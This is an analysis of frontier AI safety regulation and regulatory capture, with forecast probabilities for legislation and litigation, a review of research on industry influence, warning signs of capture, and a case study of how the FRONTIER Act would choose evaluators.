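| Another state enacts mandatory outside audits of frontier developers, after Anthropic or OpenAI endorsed the bill before its final vote | 50% | December 31, 2027 | State law, dated company statements or testimony |
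| If either chamber of Congress passes a bill requiring outside evaluation of frontier labs, the first such bill lets labs choose their evaluator | 65% | December 31, 2028; void if none passes | Text of the bill as passed |
| None of the five labs endorses a US bill requiring government approval before every frontier release | 75% | December 31, 2027 | Company statements and the bill's text |
| One of the five labs sues to block part of California's, New York's or Illinois's frontier safety law | 20% | December 31, 2028 | Court filings |
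| One of the five labs asks an EU court to annul a decision enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | 30% | December 31, 2028 | EU court records |
| Anthropic or OpenAI settles with the FTC on terms that include duties on safety or safety claims | 35% | December 31, 2028 | Published FTC order or agreement |

Democrats and Trump would probably have to agree before Congress could override state safety laws. Suppose there is a 50% chance that both chambers pass some frontier safety bill by the end of 2028, and a 65% chance that such a bill becomes law. The chance of a binding federal law is then about 33%. If half of such laws would include a ceiling on state rules, the chance of a law with a ceiling is about 16%. The parties had trouble agreeing even before the election. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted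 a duty of care, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws. Their talks had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic both support incident reporting, so a joint endorsement depends on whether they back the same bill and whether a third lab joins them. Google is the most likely to join, but it would have less reason to if the bill were Democratic and left states free to go further. Another state audit law seems about 60% likely to pass by the end of 2027, given the Massachusetts bill and the Illinois precedent. If one passes, there is perhaps an 85% chance that OpenAI or Anthropic will have endorsed it in time, which makes the combined probability 51%.

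Binding rules will more likely than not give labs a choice of evaluator, because that is the obvious compromise between Anthropic's draft and the updated FRONTIER Act. The main reason for doubt is that Democrats will control both chambers and have already proposed that the government assign evaluators. If they pass that version, the claim that labs can weaken outside checks would be less persuasive.

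The forecast gives a 25% chance that a lab will endorse a rule requiring approval before release, though none now supports one. The chance is this high partly because OpenAI moved from asking for relief from state laws to asking for mandatory national rules in about 18 months. Another serious incident could move a lab further, especially if its leaders believed they were close to AI that improves itself.

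Labs have little reason to sue over any of the three state laws, because the laws cost little to obey and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity. xAI is the most likely plaintiff because it has already sued a state over an AI law. A lawsuit should become more likely after January 2028, when Illinois's audit requirement begins and makes that state's law more expensive to obey.

The European Commission has perhaps a 40% chance of fining one of the five labs or issuing a binding order against it by the end of 2028. Its staff is small and Trump has threatened retaliation, but it was already preparing investigations in December 2026. If the Commission does act, there is about a 70% chance that the lab will challenge the decision before the forecast resolves, partly because the law's exemption for research gives it a plausible argument. The overall chance of such a challenge is therefore about 28%.

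The FTC seems about 50% likely to bring a case or reach the point of settling one by the end of 2028. If it does, at least one of the two labs is about 70% likely to settle, since companies often prefer agreed terms to a public trial about their safety failures. OpenAI is more likely to settle than Anthropic, because Anthropic has shown it will fight the government in court when it thinks officials have singled it out.

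## How to recognize regulatory capture

A rule that favors an industry does not by itself prove regulatory capture. Legislators sometimes give an industry what it wants because the industry has a good argument, or because someone else wanted the same thing. If Congress requires outside evaluations but lets the labs choose their own evaluators, critics will probably call it capture, and they could be right, but they would need evidence beyond the rule itself.

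### Two theories of what firms want

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. He concluded that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). In this account, established companies want strict rules because the rules keep rivals out. A $20 million annual license fee would be 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, but 20% for a startup that takes in $100 million. If the fee keeps the startup out of the market, the large company may gain more than it pays.

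Later researchers pointed out that industries also use their influence to get weak rules, lax enforcement or no rules. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls this corrosive capture. Corrosive capture describes the tobacco industry better than Stigler's theory does, because tobacco companies fought smoking restrictions to protect sales.

Dickinson, a law professor, applies Stigler's theory to technology. A few large companies gain a lot from a badly designed rule, while the harm to each member of the public is too small to be worth fighting over. Companies like Google and Facebook are therefore likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Dickinson would rather rely on general law, such as contract and tort law, than on new statutes for each technology. Relying on general law would avoid one kind of capture, but a company that wanted weak rules would lobby for the same approach.

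One test of the theories is whether companies support exemptions for small developers. Under Stigler's theory, an established lab should oppose them because exempt rivals avoid the cost of complying. But OpenAI asked California's governor in 2025 to spare small companies, and the state safety laws exempt most developers with less than $500 million in revenue. Stigler's theory therefore seems a poor explanation of how established labs treat startups. It could still apply among the large labs if one backs a requirement that it already meets and its rivals do not.

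### What an accuser has to show

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. A bad law that no company asked for is therefore not capture. If OpenAI had drafted Illinois's audit requirement, that would be capture only if the requirement harmed the public.

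Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a standard of proof for capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). An accuser must state what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted, and show that the industry did something that plausibly caused the move. A rule that matches a company's wishes does not meet this standard on its own.

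People disagree most about what the public interest requires. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, they got 14 different goals. Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named preventing harm, but others also wanted innovation, competitiveness or legal certainty. An exemption for small developers could look like good policy to someone who mainly values innovation and like capture to someone worried about catastrophic risk. It helps to choose a benchmark, such as an expert panel's recommendations or a law's stated purpose, before looking at who lobbied.

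Because most lobbying is private, it is hard to prove that a company caused a change in regulation. The most convincing evidence is a dated request from the company, a matching change soon afterward, and no sign that anyone else wanted it.

Companies also accuse each other of regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some warnings about capture from businesses that would benefit from fewer rules. They cite a study of Boston, where talk of capture helped legitimize deregulating taxis and similar services. An accusation of capture can therefore be a lobbying tactic, and it needs the same evidence as any other claim about motives.

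### What experts saw in early 2024

Wei and colleagues conducted their 17 interviews online in January and February 2024. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees, who were anonymous, included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Four interviews were with experts on the European Union or Britain. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed interviewees a list of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most. These are the counts they reported:

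| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---:|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, meet officials privately, hold events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers through money, jobs or computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release only favorable facts | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical skill or fame | 7 |
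| Media capture | Influence coverage, for example by paying for content | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or favors such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of bodies that write standards | 1 |
| Information overload | Submit more material than officials can assess | 1 |

Several interviewees gave voluntary safety policies as an example of agenda-setting. One said that announcements like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in effect set the agenda for regulation. The state laws passed since then support this, because they adopted those policies' planning and disclosure provisions. But agenda-setting is not necessarily harmful, because legislators might have written worse laws without those policies as models.

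On academic capture, interviewees worried that university researchers depend on companies for the computing power they need to study large models. One recalled asking a group of critics of corporate influence, at a conference on AI fairness, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had.

Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. The majority feared rules that were too weak. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hurt competitors. One said AI developers were not yet trying to do this because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. Another thought the cost of regulation could hardly matter to anyone spending a billion dollars to train a model.

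The counts show in how many interviews a channel was treated as important, not how much influence companies gained through it. The sample was small and not random, and the list of channels may have prompted some answers. Excluding the labs' employees made the sample more independent but left out the people who know most about what the labs ask for in private.

The larger problem is the study's age. The interviewees judged that policy was not captured, but they were describing a situation that has mostly disappeared. In early 2024 no government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so there was little policy to capture. Three US states have since passed frontier safety laws, and the European Commission can fine developers. AI super PACs spent $79 million on the 2026 elections, whereas donations and gifts came up as important in only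 four of the interviews. The labs also have successful products now, so one reason for dismissing Stigler's theory no longer applies.

### Evidence from public comments

Companies may also influence regulators by supplying information that the regulators use. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for this in comments on 40 federal dockets, the public files for proposed rules and requests for information. They started with 13,698 comments from ten agencies' dockets on AI and kept 2,664 after removing short comments, mass mailings and unreadable files. They then used language models to find the sources each comment cited.

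Among comments of equal length, those from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. This suggests that companies were not overwhelming officials with research. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators.

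Two details complicate this result. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses did, so companies may leave the more formal arguments to the groups that represent them. Also, 38 organizations, or 5% of those studied, made 55% of all self-citations. Only ten of the 38 were businesses, while 13 were civil society groups and nine were universities. A regulator worried about self-serving evidence should therefore watch particular organizations in every sector.

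The number of citations is also an imperfect measure of information. A lab could describe its own unpublished test results without citing anything, and an official might find that more persuasive than 50 academic papers. The study did not examine private meetings. It also classified commenters by type of organization, so it would count a lab-funded nonprofit as civil society and could not detect the link between corporate grants and nonprofits' comments that Bertrand and colleagues found.

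The study also could not measure influence on the final rules, because many of the dockets have not led to any. Tran and colleagues describe earlier research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the times an agency cited a comment, it made no related change to the binding text. Love argued that agencies discuss comments partly to protect their rules in court. Bertrand and colleagues found that agencies' explanations of their rules resembled the comments of firms with allied nonprofits. Love's research is a reason for caution about that finding, because an agency can reply to a company at length without making the change it wanted.

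### Ten warning signs

None of the following signs proves capture, because each also has an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Where to look | Innocent explanation | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs choose their own auditors | Bills, audit contracts | Few groups have the skills, and access must be secure | Whether labs drop auditors who report problems |
| A threshold sits just above current models | Successive drafts, estimates of training compute | Legislators want to spare small developers | Whether the threshold moved after a lab lobbied, and whether exempt models are as dangerous |
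| A federal ceiling replaces state laws with no real standard | The override clause and the federal duties | Conflicting state laws cost too much | Whether the lab would accept a strict uniform standard |
| Staff move between labs and regulators | Job histories, ethics filings | Few people understand frontier models | Whether officials who move decide differently from colleagues on similar cases |
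| Legislators pass a law but do not fund enforcement | Budgets, staff numbers, cases opened | Budgets are tight or the agency is new | Whether labs lobbied against the money |
| Experts do not disclose industry funding | Tax records, grant lists, testimony | Donors support people who already agree with them | Whether experts' positions change after a grant |
| A regulator relies on a lab's own account | Redactions, private and public versions of reports | The details are trade secrets | Whether outsiders with full access reach the same conclusion |
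| A late amendment matches a company's request | Letters, bill versions, committee analyses | The company found a real drafting error | Whether independent experts asked for the same change |
| A leading lab backs costly duties | Compliance costs, number of new competitors | The danger is real and the lab already manages it | Whether it still backs them when small rivals are exempt |
| A lab supports a bill publicly but opposes it privately | Meeting records, trade groups' letters | It likes the aim but dislikes one clause | Whether its private changes would remove the main duty |

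One interviewee gave Wei and colleagues an example of a staff move. A top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. The connection may have helped, but Microsoft was also one of the most important companies in AI. Comparing Microsoft with similar companies that had not hired from Schumer's office would be more informative.

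The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows two other signs. Under the bill's text on LegiScan, the new federal office could raise but not lower the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that determine which developers the law covers. That matters if training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, then after three years a developer could match a model at today's threshold with one-eighth of the computing power. The law would not cover the new model even if it were just as dangerous.

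This limit has a reasonable explanation. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold would gradually cover more small companies, and Congress may prefer to decide for itself when to extend a law with large fines. In a statement, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office emphasized sparing smaller innovators from red tape. Showing capture would require evidence that a lab asked for the one-way rule, or that the sponsors, after labs objected, rejected a power to lower the thresholds.

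The July bill also required developers to pay fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them. The office would have needed money from Congress to license verification organizations and review incident reports. Many agencies depend on annual budgets, so this is weak evidence of regulatory capture by itself. The evidence would be stronger if labs praised the law in public while their lobbyists worked to cut the office's budget.

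### Who would choose the evaluators?

The FRONTIER Act's rules on evaluators are a useful case for the full test, because the sponsors published more than one version.

An evaluator should be able to report a serious problem without losing work because of it, which makes this a sensible benchmark. Accountants have long worried about this. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, called the July bill a meaningful step but argued that it lacked truly independent verification. The benchmark is open to dispute because an independent evaluator could still harm the public through incompetence or by leaking a lab's secrets.

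The July bill met part of this benchmark. Labs would have hired their own compliance auditors, but neither company could have had a financial interest in the other, and payment could not have depended on the result. The largest labs would also have had to hire licensed verification organizations, which would have sent their reports to the government and the lab at the same time, at least every six months, and disclosed any limits on their access. The government would have had to revoke an organization's license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the organization had already identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

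The lab would still have chosen among the licensed organizations. Suppose there are three, with a 90%, 60% and 30% chance of reporting a particular weakness. If officials assign one at random, the chance of a report is 60%. If the lab picks the most lenient, it is 30%. Stricter licensing that excludes the worst organization raises the chance to 75% with random assignment and 60% with the lab's pick. Licensing helps, but the lab's choice still makes a report less likely.

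Other provisions could have made a lenient verifier harder to catch. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, licensed organizations would have had broad immunity from lawsuits, except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The public also could not have obtained their reports through freedom-of-information requests. Both provisions have innocent explanations. Verifiers might refuse the work if one mistake could bankrupt them, and their reports would contain security details.

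So the July bill fell short of the benchmark, but the test also requires a shift away from it, and the available versions do not show one. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the June draft already required large developers to retain a licensed verification organization. Trahan's November version, in which the government assigns evaluators, is closer to the benchmark. Until she publishes the full text, nobody can check how officials would make the assignments or whether labs could object to them.

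The evidence that industry caused the July design is also weak. OpenAI published its own federal blueprint on June 2, two days before the June draft appeared, and Sam Altman met congressional leaders that week, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. But the sponsors could not have written a 269-page draft in two days, so any influence must have come earlier. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed third-party safety reviews. Endorsing a published plan shows that a company can accept it, but does not show that the company shaped it.

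Another plausible origin of the idea is Dean Ball's 2025 plan for private certifiers, which also let labs choose among them. Ball published it well before joining OpenAI. Obernolte's office quoted another sponsor, Scott Peters, who credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the bill. Sponsors often make such claims, but people can check this one against what those groups asked for.

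On this evidence, the July version was not regulatory capture. It fell short of one reasonable benchmark, but there is no known shift toward industry and no evidence that a lab caused its design. It also never became law, so there was no policy outcome to judge.

If Congress started in 2027 with a plan for the government to assign evaluators and ended with the self-certified evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill, someone alleging capture could point to a shift and to a company that wanted it. They would still need to establish why legislators agreed. Legislators might have needed Republican votes, or found too few qualified evaluators to assign. Emails, meeting records and earlier drafts could help show the reason.

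California's SB 53 comes closer to meeting the test, because legislators dropped its audits to satisfy opponents, against the advice of the governor's experts. But nobody has shown which opponents asked for that change or whether the bill would have passed with the audits. A legislator who gives up audits to save the rest of a bill may be getting the public the best law that could pass.

### Safeguards and how well they work

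Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, independent funding for researchers and auditors, stricter ethics rules, and earlier access to policymaking for groups outside industry. They present these as preliminary ideas and did not test them.

Disclosure is the easiest of these to require. Most of the interviewees doubted it would be enough, and one expected publishing lobbyists' meetings with officials to help only slightly. But disclosure also lets outsiders detect capture. Bertrand and colleagues could connect corporate grants with nonprofits' comments only because US foundations must report their grants to the tax authorities. Nobody could do the same for all the money in AI politics, because some of it passes through nonprofits that do not have to name their donors. Whistleblower protection, which Americans for Responsible Innovation found missing from the July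 bill, would also help outsiders detect capture.

Limits on moving between labs and government have a larger drawback. A long ban on working for a lab after leaving a regulator could discourage the few people who understand frontier models from becoming regulators. Requiring officials to stay out of decisions about a recent or future employer would deter fewer people, though it works only if someone checks. One interviewee said ethics offices often do not know enough about AI companies to review conflicts of interest properly. Better pay and more interesting work at regulators would also make the labs less attractive, but Congress would have to fund these changes.

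Letting states set stricter rules than the federal government is another kind of protection against capture. If federal law set only a minimum standard and labs captured the federal regulator, Illinois could still require its own audits. If federal law barred stricter state rules, the capture would affect every state, much as tobacco lobbying of state legislatures stopped many cities from passing stricter smoking rules. The drawback of letting states go further is that companies would have to follow more than one set of rules.

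The safeguard with the best evidence is changing how auditors are chosen and paid. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed rate from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. These auditors falsely reported factories as compliant much less often, and the factories then cut their pollution.

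The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve without the central fund and the rechecks. Measuring smoke twice is also much easier than checking a judgment that a model is safe enough. Still, the experiment tested the conflict of interest that the July bill would have left in place.

Random assignment could also reduce the risk that officials punish a lab by choosing a hostile evaluator for it. Anthropic has reason to worry about this after its disputes with the Trump administration. If a lottery matched labs with licensed evaluators, and all the labs paid into a common fund, neither labs nor officials could choose an evaluator for the answer they wanted. Officials could still abuse their control over licenses, so evaluators would need a way to challenge a license denial in court.
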